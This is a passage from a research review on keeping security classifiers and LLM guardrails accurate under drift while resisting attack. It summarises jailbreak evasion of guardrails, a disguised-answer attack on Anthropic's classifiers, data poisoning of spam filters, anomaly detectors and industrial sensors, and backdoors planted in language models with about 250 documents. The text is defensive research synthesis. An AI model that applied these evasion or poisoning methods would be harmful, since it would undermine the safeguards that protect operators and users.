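The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it, which is its main limitation as evidence about defence. The jailbreaks changed as users found prompts that worked on chatbots, not in response to each new detector. The results therefore show that retraining can keep up with this kind of change, but not how long it would work against an attacker who tests every new version.

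Self-labelling also fails on new kinds of attack. The researchers tried two automated methods that produce jailbreaks unlike any in the dataset. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a language model, the self-labelled detector caught 10% of those from one method and 14% of those from the other. Retraining the detector on its own labels would add most of the missed prompts to the next training set as benign examples, which could make the mistake harder to correct.

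An alternative method, active monitoring, caught 51% and 79% of the same prompts because it detects jailbreaks by their effect on the model. When a prompt gets a harmful answer, the monitor replaces the harmful request with ten others and checks how many kinds of harmful answer the model gives. If there are at least five, it classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. On the main dataset it missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, so it was less accurate on familiar attacks. It is probably best used to find new tactics for people to label.

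### Expert labels for new malware

Malware analysts usually rely on active learning, in which experts label a selection of new files and engineers retrain the classifier on them. One method is to select the files that the classifier labels with the least confidence. This focuses the experts' time on doubtful cases, but it can miss malware that the classifier labels as harmless with high confidence.

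Saul and colleagues tested a decision-tree classifier on Windows files collected between September 2019 and September 2020. They trained it on the first month and measured its errors in each of the next twelve. For malware from families in the training data, the miss rate rose from 3.6% in the first test month to 15.3% in the last. For new families, it fell from 50.3% to 27.0%, though it varied widely in between.

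New families are harder to detect, but they made up 15% of the malware in the last month and accounted for only about a quarter of that month's misses. The rest were files from families the classifier had already seen, in versions that had presumably changed since training. A few fresh labels can help a lot with such changes. Retraining the classifier every month with expert labels for a random 1% of the previous month's files, about 66 files on average, cut its average miss rate over the year from 6.4% to 4.2% and its false positive rate from 0.10% to 0.08%.

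Old examples remain useful in this field because old malware is still malware, and in the jailbreak study a prompt's correct label never changes, even though different prompts become common. An operator who trains only on recent attacks risks letting old ones work again. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, Mishra and Stamp (2025) found that a model trained only once sometimes regained accuracy later, and they suggest that malware writers had reused old variants. Their main result was that retraining only after a drift alarm came within about 1% of the accuracy of constant retraining, with about 40% fewer trainings, which agrees with the 2026 malware comparison described earlier.

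Better inputs can reduce the need for retraining. The decision-tree classifier used features such as file size and the frequency of different bytes, which a malware writer can change without altering what the program does. Saul and colleagues added evidence from running each file in an isolated environment. A language model used reports on the first month's malware to write detection rules, such as rules that flag suspicious changes to system settings. The combined system, Trident, took a majority vote of the decision-tree classifier, the rules and the language model's classification based on each file's report.

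Without any retraining, Trident missed 3.6% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.03%, both lower than for the classifier with monthly updates. The language model may have seen the old malware in its training data, but when the researchers repeated the rule-writing with malware from 2026, which was too recent for that, the rules caught 93.9% of new samples, compared with 94.2% in the main test. A more lasting weakness is that some malware detects the isolated environment and behaves harmlessly there, so the rules have little malicious behaviour to detect.

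### When retraining weakens a hardened detector

McFadden and colleagues showed that keeping up with new malware and resisting deliberate disguise are largely separate problems. They used seven kinds of Android detector and apps from 2021 to 2024, and combined active learning with adversarial training, a way to make a detector harder to evade. For the active learning, each month's update added labels for the 400 apps the detector was least sure about.

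In adversarial training, defenders attack their own detector before real attackers do. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers trained a new program to disguise malware from the current detector, collected the disguised malware that got through, labelled it as malware and retrained the detector with it.

The table shows how each combination performed over three years. The F1 score combines precision with the share of malware caught, and 100 is perfect. The last two columns give the attack success rate, first for attackers who had full access to the original detector and then for attackers who had trained on a stand-in and saw only verdicts.

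| Method | F1 score on ordinary apps | Attack success, full access | Attack success, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Adversarial training, then robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Adversarial training stopped almost every attack but did little about drift. Active learning nearly doubled the F1 score, but it barely hindered attackers. Applying ordinary active learning to the adversarially trained detectors raised the success rate of attackers with full access from 0.1% to 19.4%. This is probably because the newly labelled apps included no disguised malware, so each update fitted the detector to ordinary apps and made it lose some of what it had learned about disguises.

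Robust active learning avoids most of this loss. Each update repeats adversarial training on the newly collected malware and adds the disguised versions to the training data. The F1 score was almost as high as with ordinary active learning, and attackers with full access succeeded only 0.6% of the time. An operator who hardens a detector once and then retrains it only on ordinary new data should therefore expect to lose part of the protection, and should test every new model against disguised malware as well as recent samples.

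Newer training data did not protect detectors in the simpler attacks either. A program trained to disguise malware from one year's detector was just as successful against a detector of the same type trained on another year's data, because the program had learned a general way of making malware look harmless.

The attackers in the table trained once and never adapted to the updated detectors, so their near-zero success rates don't show how well retraining works against attackers who do adapt. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the disguises used in it. In another experiment, the researchers hardened detectors using half of the available pieces of harmless code. Attackers limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but attackers with the full collection succeeded 91.3% of the time. Hardening also lowered the average F1 score on ordinary apps in the first month from 80.4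 to 74.8.

### Keeping language-model safety classifiers current

Guardrails for language models have the same weakness as malware detectors. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave the guardrail LlamaGuard 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, and it blocked 72%. When they rewrote the same prompts in three jailbreak styles, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%. Their own guardrail, AdaptiveGuard, looks for prompts unlike its training data and fine-tunes itself on them. It typically reached its best performance against a new attack after two updates.

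Like other methods that monitor inputs, AdaptiveGuard can miss a harmful change that looks ordinary. Ming and colleagues tested it on six threats that had got past Sangfor's guardrail. It never detected two of them, both kinds of misinformation, because their wording looked ordinary.

Once staff have confirmed a threat and supplied at least 30 examples, Sangfor's system uses several language models to write about 4,000 more. Half are harmful, and the other half are harmless prompts in the same style or on the same subject, which train the guardrail not to block everything that resembles the threat. The original guardrail blocked 67% of harmless role-play prompts and missed 57% of harmful gambling requests.

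The system then runs the current guardrail on each new example eight times. It keeps every example that the guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some of the easy ones. In the two cases examined in detail, training on this selection made the guardrail about as accurate as training on all 4,000 examples, so the main benefit of the selection is a smaller training set.

Each update starts from the same base model and uses the data kept from all earlier rounds, so the guardrail can still detect old threats. Sangfor releases the new model only if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and hasn't fallen by more than 5 points on any earlier one. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, and staff took over.

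*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a method for generating training data from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. When a new threat appears, developers can revise the rules and generate new data without waiting for many real examples, although someone still has to recognise the threat.

Sometimes new training data is not enough because the classifier doesn't receive the information it needs. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's answer without seeing the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers got harmful answers through by disguising them so that they made sense only alongside the prompt. Retraining the second classifier would not let it recognise such answers, because it still couldn't see the prompt.

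The researchers therefore replaced both classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, although two cases are too few for a precise comparison. Only one of those two attacks worked on every target question, and it took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four such attacks on the old system.

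Companies also try to discover new attacks sooner. Anthropic pays rewards for reports of jailbreaks that work on many requests, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of new ones. OpenAI has worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, which repeatedly attacked prototype safeguards while OpenAI strengthened them between attacks. Such tests find some tactics before release, when attackers cannot yet use them.

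### Tactics that are not in the training data

Sangfor's results show that retraining on known tactics helps little with the next one. The company dealt with six threats in turn and tested every version of its guardrail on all of them. The table gives the F1 score for each of the last five threats before any updates, just before the update for that threat, and just after it.

| Threat, in order of update | Original guardrail | After updates for earlier threats only | After the update for this threat |
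|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play prompts | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Updates for earlier threats raised the scores on a new threat by about 7 points on average, and the update for that threat raised them by a further 36. Retraining therefore helped only slightly until Sangfor had examples of a tactic, after which it was very effective. The attacks used to measure the final scores didn't adapt to the new guardrail.

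Determined testers can find new attacks quickly even after developers block earlier ones. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's report on its GPT-5.6 model says that the UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks for a wide range of cyberattack requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

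An operator needs other protection between a tactic's first use and the release of a retrained model. Anthropic, for example, combines its classifiers with access controls, safety training of the language model, and monitoring after the fact. These measures can limit the damage from an attack that the classifier doesn't recognise.

Retraining also doesn't protect against planted training data. At Sangfor, a person must confirm an update before the system starts it. Removing this step could shorten the update cycle a little, but Ming and colleagues write that they keep it because it makes the system hard to poison.

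## How retraining lets an attacker into the training data

Retraining takes new examples from the inputs a classifier receives in use, and some of those inputs come from attackers. A spam filter that retrains on last week's mail trains partly on messages that spammers wrote. This usually helps because the filter needs examples of current spam. But a spammer who expects the filter to train on a message can write that message to influence the filter's next version, even if the current version blocks it.

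Laishram and Phoha (2016), who propose a method called *Curie* for filtering out poisoned data, give the example of a login system that recognises people by traits such as their walk. Because people's walks change, the system stores recent data in a buffer and periodically trains a new model on it. Anyone who can get data into the buffer, including an impostor, has some influence over whom the next model accepts.

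### What the attacker has to control

Most attackers can't edit an operator's stored data, but many can add to it. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) calls this "append" permission without "write" permission. Sending an email or uploading a file to a site that collects malware samples may be enough.

Attackers vary in how much control they have over the labels. Spammers who report their own spam as good mail choose the labels. In a clean-label attack, the operator labels every planted example correctly, and the harm comes from the inputs alone. If a classifier labels its own training data, an attacker can get a wrong label by sending an input that the classifier already misclassifies.

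The planted data must also be in place when the operator collects the training set. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies gives the example of Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its text twice a month at known times. An attacker can insert false text just before a snapshot, leaving editors too little time to correct it. According to an analysis cited in the guidance, attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. An attacker who doesn't know a company's retraining schedule can plant data repeatedly.

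*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker's strength by how many updates the attacker can poison, how much they can change in each, and whether the changes push the data in a consistent direction or only add noise. The size of each update also matters, because a hundred planted examples are 0.1% of a training set of 100,000 but 20% of a 500-example update. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) warns that most standard defences assume only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned, which makes them unsuitable for models that learn from one batch after another.

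The same paper divides poisoning attacks by their aim. An attacker may want to damage the classifier's performance in general, cause errors on particular inputs, or plant a backdoor. General damage is the easiest to notice because it raises the error rate that operators monitor. A targeted error or a backdoor can leave that rate almost unchanged.

### How forgetting makes a model easier to move

Kloft and Laskov worked out how much planted data an attacker needs to mislead a simple anomaly detector, a program that flags inputs unlike the normal ones. Their detector averages normal data points to find a centre. It accepts any new point within a fixed radius of the centre, then updates the centre to include that point. An attacker whose malicious point lies outside the radius can plant acceptable points that gradually drag the centre towards it. A planted point moves the centre most when it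 lies at the edge of the accepted region.

If the detector keeps all its past data, each new point has less weight than the one before. The first planted point moves the centre by about 1/n of a radius, and the i-th by about 1/(n + i). The sum of these steps is at most ln(1 + i/n), so moving the centre by D radii takes at least this many points:

i = n × (e^D − 1)

Now suppose the detector gives its data a fixed total weight of n points. Whenever it adds a new point, it removes one point's worth of the current average. Every planted point then moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, however many came before, and the attacker needs:

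i = n × D

The difference grows quickly with distance. For a detector with 1,000 stored points:

| Distance to move the centre | Planted points if all data are kept | Planted points with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 radii | 649 | 500 |
| 1 radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,413 | 5,000 |

These figures assume that the detector starts with clean data and that its radius never changes. They also assume a very strong attacker, who knows the exact position of the centre and supplies all the new data.

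The fixed-window formula also holds on average if the detector discards a random old point each time. If it discards the oldest point, as a trailing window does, the attacker needs even fewer planted points, because the oldest point lies behind the moving centre and removing it pushes the centre further forward. With the same strategy, about 1,160 planted points move the centre by two radii.

Forgetting old points also makes a window useful against drift. If legitimate data move to a new average, a trailing window of 1,000 points contains only new data after 1,000 arrivals. An average that also includes 10,000 older points has moved only 9% of the way by then. Planted points shift the average in the same way, so a shorter window speeds up both adaptation and attack. Doubling the window halves the effect of each planted point but also doubles the time needed to adapt.

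Keeping all the data protects much less against malicious inputs that already look nearly normal. Kloft and Laskov compared 20 real attacks on web servers with ordinary web traffic from a research institute and found that the attacks were only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region. With 1,000 stored points, moving the centre by 0.18 radii takes 197 planted points if the detector keeps everything and 180 if it uses a fixed window. In this case, an operator who kept all the data would lose the ability to adapt and gain almost no security.

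A steady supply of legitimate data is a better protection. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points and the legitimate ones are still centred where they were. Each planted point pushes the centre forward by 1/n of a radius, while each legitimate point pulls it back by D/n on average. The push and pull balance when:

D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 20% of the data can therefore move the centre by only a quarter of a radius on average, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by two radii would take two-thirds of the data. For the 20 real attacks, the attacker would have to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of traffic. When Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack that needed 15.2%, it succeeded with a 16% share and failed with 14%. A busy website is much harder to poison than a quiet one because the attacker must send more requests to reach the same share.

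This limit depends on the detector continuing to accept legitimate data. Once the centre has moved far enough, the detector starts to reject some normal inputs, and those inputs no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore also stop the updates when the false alarm rate exceeds a set maximum.

### Poisoning a spam filter with real spam

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that correct labels don't prevent poisoning. They attacked SpamBayes, a popular spam filter, assuming that an organisation retrains it periodically, for example weekly, on all the mail it receives. The attacker could write the body of an email but not its header, and the organisation correctly labelled every attack email as spam.

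SpamBayes gives each word a score, which before some smoothing is:

share of spam with the word / (share of spam with the word + share of good mail with the word)

The attack emails contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. Suppose a word appears in 50 of 5,000 good messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages. Its spam score is 0.1%/(0.1% + 1.0%), or 9%. Adding 101 attack emails with the word to the spam raises its count to 106 of 5,101 spam messages and its score to 68%. A small number of emails can do this because most words are rare, and one long email can raise the scores of thousands of words at once.

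Attack emails making up 1% of a spam filter's training set, alongside 10,000 ordinary messages, caused it to misclassify 36% of good mail. The aim was to make the filter so unreliable that people would turn it off and see all the spam. The attack emails were few but long. When they made up 2% of messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined, so a simple length check would have caught them.

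In a second, narrower attack, a company might try to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid by sending the customer spam containing words that the bid will probably use. Nelson and colleagues added 300 such emails to 5,000 ordinary ones. Guessing 30% of the words in a target message was enough to change the filter's classification of 60% of the targets, though they tested only 20 targets.

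The researchers then tried measuring each email's effect before training on it, by training small filters with and without the email and comparing their performance on 50 test messages. Each email from the broad attack caused an average of at least 6.8 more errors on good mail, while ordinary spam caused at most 4.4, so a simple cutoff separated them perfectly. The check failed against the narrow attack because the message that attack was meant to block had not yet arrived and so wasn't among the test messages.

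### When a detector chooses its own training data

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) tests how well leaving suspicious data out of retraining protects detectors that look for false sensor readings in industrial plants. Its detector is a neural network that tries to reconstruct recent readings and raises an alarm if its error stays above a threshold. Because normal readings change over time, the operator regularly retrains the network on new readings that didn't raise an alarm.

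The attacker in this study controls one sensor. In one scenario, the sensor reports that a full water tank is nearly empty, so the plant keeps pumping until the tank overflows. The detector would catch a sudden false reading of this size, but a smaller one raises no alarm and goes into the next training set. After retraining, the detector tolerates readings slightly further from the truth, so the attacker can send a larger false reading. The attacker repeats this until the detector accepts the reading that causes the overflow.

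Kravchik and colleagues simulated seven such attacks using data from a small water treatment plant built for research in Singapore. They tried each against detectors that examined sequences of four different lengths, for 28 cases in all. A simple method that moved the readings step by step towards the target succeeded in 25 cases, using between 1 and 39 poisoned samples, each a stretch of false readings. A more elaborate method succeeded in 20.

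All three failures of the simple method involved the same attack, on detectors with a stricter alarm threshold. At the usual threshold, this attack needed only one or two poisoned samples. Stricter thresholds therefore help, but overly strict ones cause false alarms. Running two detectors side by side also helped in a test on artificial data. The attacker needed 8 poisoned samples to mislead one detector and 5 to mislead the other, but 62 to mislead both at once.

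The attacker in these simulations knew everything about the detector, including when the operator would retrain it. The researchers consider this realistic for attackers backed by a government, but most attackers would know less. The simulations also used recorded data, so the study doesn't show whether someone could carry out the attack in a running plant before operators noticed or normal changes undid the poisoning.

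Treating every reading without an alarm as normal is a form of self-labelling, and self-labelling can carry an error forward even without an attacker. Suppose a spam filter has seen a phrase in 20 correctly labelled messages, 8 of them spam. It estimates a 40% chance of spam and lets messages with the phrase through. Then a new scam starts using the phrase in 100 messages a week. The filter labels all of them as good and trains on them:

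| Messages with the phrase | Labelled spam | Labelled good | Estimated chance of spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| After one week | 8 | 112 | 7% |
| After four weeks | 8 | 412 | 2% |

All 400 new messages were spam, yet the filter now rates the phrase as almost certainly harmless. The error is also harder to correct after four weeks, because raising the phrase's estimated spam probability above 50% would take 405 more correctly labelled spam messages, up from five at the start.

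Self-labelling is attractive because expert labels are expensive. *MORPH* (2024), for example, adapts a malware detector to drift using the detector's own predictions, and investigates how much this can reduce the need for human labels. In the jailbreak study described earlier, self-labelling worked well when the detector started out accurate and the new attacks resembled old ones. An attacker can look for inputs that don't resemble the old attacks.

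Wrong labels can also do damage more than once, because some continually updated models store old examples and train on them again at every update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a single corrupted stored example affects each later update.

### Telling drift from poisoning

An operator who notices a change in the data has to decide whether to retrain on the new data or keep it out of the training set. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's rule of thumb is to go by the speed of the change, because attackers often want to change a model's behaviour quickly and by a large amount, whereas natural drift usually begins with small losses in performance.

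Poisoning through retraining gives attackers a reason to be slow. The water plant's detector excluded abrupt changes from its training data, so only gradual poisoning could get in. *BEBP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduces chronic poisoning, a slow attack on network intrusion detectors. At each retraining, the attacker adds examples that the current detector classifies as normal but that are close to its boundary with malicious traffic. This moves the next model's boundary slightly towards the malicious side, and the attacker repeats the process. An operator who checks only the speed of the change could easily mistake this for drift.

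Natural changes can also be sudden. Two of the guidance's examples of drift, a switch from miles to kilometres and a company merger, could happen overnight. The pandemic and the Cloudflare outage, both described earlier, changed data abruptly without any attacker.

Even if most attacks were abrupt, most abrupt changes could still be natural. As an invented example, suppose 5% of harmful changes are attacks, and that 80% of attacks but only 20% of natural changes are abrupt. Out of 1,000 harmful changes, 40 would be abrupt attacks and 190 would be abrupt natural changes. An abrupt change would then have a 17% chance of being an attack, compared with about 1% for a gradual change. With numbers like these, the rule could help an operator decide what to investigate first, but it would not be reliable enough to identify an attack on its own.

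A backdoor may not produce a noticeable change of either kind, even once someone uses it, if inputs with the trigger are rare.

The source of new data often helps distinguish drift from poisoning better than the speed of the change does. If an unfamiliar pattern comes from thousands of long-standing customers, it is probably drift. If most of it comes from a few recently created accounts, poisoning is more likely. The guidance recommends recording where data came from and how it has changed, which makes this comparison possible. The comparison is less reliable when an attacker controls many established accounts or a trusted sensor.

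### Attacks on drift detectors

Drift detectors are part of the retraining loop, so attackers have reasons to evade them or set them off. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested attacks on a malware classifier and a drift detector together. The drift detector ranked a month's new files by how unusual they were, and in most experiments analysts inspected the top 500. To succeed, a piece of malware had to be classified as harmless and stay out of the group that analysts inspected.

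In the poisoning experiments, the researchers added a trigger, a fixed set of changes that don't affect what a program does, to harmless files. The operator labelled these files correctly and used them for retraining. The researchers later added the same trigger to malware. The attacker knew only 10% of the original training data and had to design the trigger using a stand-in model.

Against the classifier alone, planting 100 Windows files, only about 0.3% of the training set, gave an attack success rate of 87% to 100%, depending on the stand-in. But the same triggers also got 96% to 100% of the malware past a classifier trained without any planted files. In this case, the triggers worked mainly as ordinary evasion, and the poisoning added little or nothing.

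The effect of poisoning was clearer on Android files when the attacker could make only 50 changes to each file. Malware with the trigger got past the unpoisoned classifier 71% to 72% of the time. After retraining with 4,000 planted files, about 5% of the training set, it got past the classifier 87% to 88% of the time. The attacker supplied every file added in the retraining, but a real update would also include legitimate files, so these results may overstate the danger.

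Adding a drift detector changed which attacks worked best. One of the two detectors tested, CADE, uses a neural network to represent each file as a point and measures its distance from the centre of each class. Larger triggers generally helped malware pass the classifier, but beyond a certain size they could make it less likely to get past both the classifier and the detector. Very large triggers made the files look unlike anything in the training data, so CADE sent them to the analysts.

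Planting more files could also weaken the attack. CADE's network has to keep enough detail about each file to reconstruct it, and a small network runs out of capacity to do this near the centre of the harmless class. In one set of Windows experiments, raising the number of planted files from 100 to 1,000 roughly doubled the average distance between triggered malware and that centre, from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger network, the distance barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.59. The protection was a side effect of the network's small size, so an operator shouldn't count on it.

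The other detector, Transcendent, measures how typical a file is of its predicted class by its distance from the boundary between classes. A file with a large trigger can be far from both the centre of the harmless class and the boundary. CADE would then flag it as drift, while Transcendent could accept it as a typical harmless file.

Other research gives some support to using drift detectors against disguised malware. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) cites a study in which an existing drift detector unexpectedly caught such malware. But tests by Yang and colleagues show that detection depends on which detector is used and how much the attacker changes the file.

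An attacker may also want to set off the alarm. Kloft and Laskov describe "red herring" attacks, in which the attacker sends junk data to cause so many false alarms that the operator turns the system off. If an alarm automatically starts retraining, junk data can also give the attacker some control over when retraining happens. The danger is greatest when the new model is trained on very little data. In the earlier DDM example, it was trained on only the 130 or so examples that arrived between the warning and the alarm. Thirty planted examples would make up 23% of that set, compared with 0.3% of a set of 10,000.

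## Why retraining can leave a poisoning attack in place

Retraining replaces a classifier, but a poisoning attack can survive in anything the operator reuses to build the new one. That may be stored training data, the old model's weights or labels that the old model produced. It may also be a pretrained base model, a general-purpose model that developers adapt to their own task. Each of these carriers needs a different kind of retraining:

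| What the operator reuses | How the attack reaches the new model | Retraining that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored training data | The new model learns from the poisoned examples again | From scratch, on data without the poisoned examples |
| The old model's weights | Fine-tuning or incremental updating starts from weights that contain the backdoor | From scratch |
| Labels from the old model | The old model gives inputs with the trigger the attacker's label, and the new model learns it | With labels from people or another trusted source |
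| A pretrained base model | Every new version starts from a base that contains the backdoor | From a different, trusted base or from random weights |

To remove a backdoor, the operator has to deal with the old weights, the training data and the labels at the same time. Suppose a company learns that its spam filter has a backdoor and trains a new filter from scratch on its mail archive. If the archive still contains the planted messages, the new filter learns the backdoor from them, even though the old weights are gone. If the company empties the archive but uses the old filter to label new mail, those labels can pass the backdoor to the new filter.

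### Poisoned examples in stored data

Suppose a company has 100,000 training examples, of which 200 are poisoned. Each month it adds 20,000 clean examples, deletes nothing, and retrains from scratch on the full dataset. After five months it has 200,000 examples, so the poisoned share has halved from 0.2% to 0.1%, but every new model still trains on all 200 poisoned examples.

A training window can remove the poisoned examples completely. Suppose the original examples also arrived at 20,000 a month, and the attacker planted all 200 in the last of those months. With a six-month window, the retraining at the start of the sixth month still includes them, as 0.17% of its 120,000 examples, but the retraining at the start of the seventh month includes none.

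This works only if the attack has stopped. An attacker who plants 34 examples a month can keep about 200 in the window indefinitely. A shorter window would clear old planted examples sooner but give each new one more weight, as in the anomaly detector described earlier.

### Why more clean data may not help

Adding clean data lowers the poisoned share of a training set. This could disable a backdoor that needs a certain share of the data, but it does little against one that needs only a certain number of poisoned examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share or the number matters in language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave the larger ones more text, as developers normally do. Each training set included 100, 250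 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments, which taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and with 100 it never worked. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Cutting the poisoned share more than 20-fold therefore made no noticeable difference.

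The researchers got similar results when they used fine-tuning to give existing models a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. According to a formula they fitted to one model's results, an 80% attack success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000.

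A likely reason is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they provide no evidence against it. Suppose a spammer gets 200 messages containing an invented word into a mail archive, all labelled as good. In the SpamBayes formula given earlier, the word's spam score before smoothing is zero, because no spam contains it. Adding 100,000 clean messages leaves the score at zero, because none of them contains the word. The score rises only when spam containing the word arrives and is labelled correctly, for example because recipients report it.

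Souly and colleagues tested a few simple backdoors in language models, so their experiments don't prove that a fixed number of examples is enough to attack every classifier. But image classifiers are also vulnerable to small amounts of poison. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) compared six attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Four of the attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time when 0.5% of the training data, or 250 images, was poisoned. Because the size of the dataset was fixed, this result doesn't show whether an attack's success depends on the share of images poisoned or the number.

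### Removing most of the poison

An operator who discovers a poisoning attack can delete the poisoned examples before retraining, but will probably not find all of them. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested how many the operator has to find. They poisoned 500 of the CIFAR-10 training images (1%) by turning about three pixels in the bottom right corner white and changing the label to one fixed class. They then deleted a random portion of the poisoned images, from 10% to 100%, to represent those the operator had found. For each portion, they trained a new model from scratch on the remaining images and measured how often it correctly classified test images with the same white pixels.

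Retraining did not help when the operator had found less than 80% of the poisoned images, and even finding 80% did not remove the backdoor. Deleting 80% of 500 poisoned images leaves 100, which is 0.2% of the remaining 49,600 images. The researchers report a similar trend in an experiment that started with only 100 poisoned images, so 100 were evidently enough to plant the backdoor.

Finding 80% of the poisoned images is hard. A developer who inspects a random tenth of the dataset, and recognises every poisoned image in it, would find about 50 of the 500. Finding 400 this way would require inspecting 40,000 images. A developer who can work out what the poisoned images have in common may be able to search for the rest automatically, but attackers try to make triggers hard to notice.

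Retraining helped more against a second kind of poisoning, in which Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. The new model's accuracy on cats and dogs rose steadily as the operator found more of the 5,000 wrong labels. This fits the explanation above, because correctly labelled cats and dogs conflict with the swapped labels, while no clean image conflicts with the trigger.

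The backdoor results were similar on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and on detecting cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. All of these experiments used one simple trigger, so the 80% figure is not a general threshold. In a later comparison, *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) similarly reports that full retraining repaired only 40.68% of the poison on average, across different amounts of poison and different shares of it found.

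### Backdoors in the old weights

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already contain the backdoor, so it can preserve the backdoor even if the operator deletes every poisoned example. Training from scratch avoids this, but in the experiments of Goel and colleagues it took an average of 50 minutes, while fine-tuning took less than 11.

There is considerable evidence, however, that further training on clean data weakens backdoors. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, trained three kinds of network on poisoned images and then fine-tuned them on a clean dataset a quarter of the size. This imitates a company that trains a model on public data and then adapts it using its own. The table gives the attack success rate when the trigger was a black square:

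| Network | Dataset | Before clean fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 74% | 4% |
| NasNet | CIFAR-10 | 74% | 9% |
| NasNet-Mobile | CIFAR-10 | 67% | 5% |
| ResNet50 | Flowers | 75% | 8% |
| NasNet | Flowers | 65% | 18% |
| NasNet-Mobile | Flowers | 33% | 5% |

Some of the attack's remaining success comes from ordinary classification errors. ResNet50 misclassified about 26% of clean CIFAR-10 images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, ResNet50 would assign about 3% of images to the attacker's class even without a backdoor, so its 4% attack success rate is close to complete removal. NasNet misclassified about 13% of clean flower images, which under the same assumption also gives about 3% for each wrong class. Its attack success rate of 18% is six times that, so the backdoor was weaker but still working.

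In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, with success rates of at least 99%. They then simulated drift by gradually rotating the digits and changing the colours of the photographs, and fine-tuned each model 15 times on new, clean data. The updates kept accuracy level, and the backdoors gradually faded. Without the updates, accuracy would have fallen from 99% to 46% on the digits and from 92% to 74% on the photographs.

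The same researchers prove that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the model's training error has a single lowest point, because training then ends near that point wherever it starts. Neural networks don't meet this condition, because many settings of their weights fit clean data equally well, and some of those settings include the backdoor. When a network already fits the clean data, further training on similar data tends to change it little.

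This would explain why faster drift removed the backdoors sooner in the experiments, since the network had more to learn and so its weights changed more. Larger adjustments to the weights at each step also helped, but when Li and colleagues kept them large throughout, accuracy fell to 91% on the digits and 60% on the photographs. A schedule that first increased the adjustments and then reduced them avoided nearly all of this loss. In most cases, a single update with this schedule was enough for a backdoor to count as removed.

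The researchers counted a backdoor as removed once its success rate fell to 50% or below, so one that still worked on four inputs out of ten would count as removed. They also assumed that the attacker poisoned the data only once. When the attacker kept poisoning later updates, the backdoors lasted longer.

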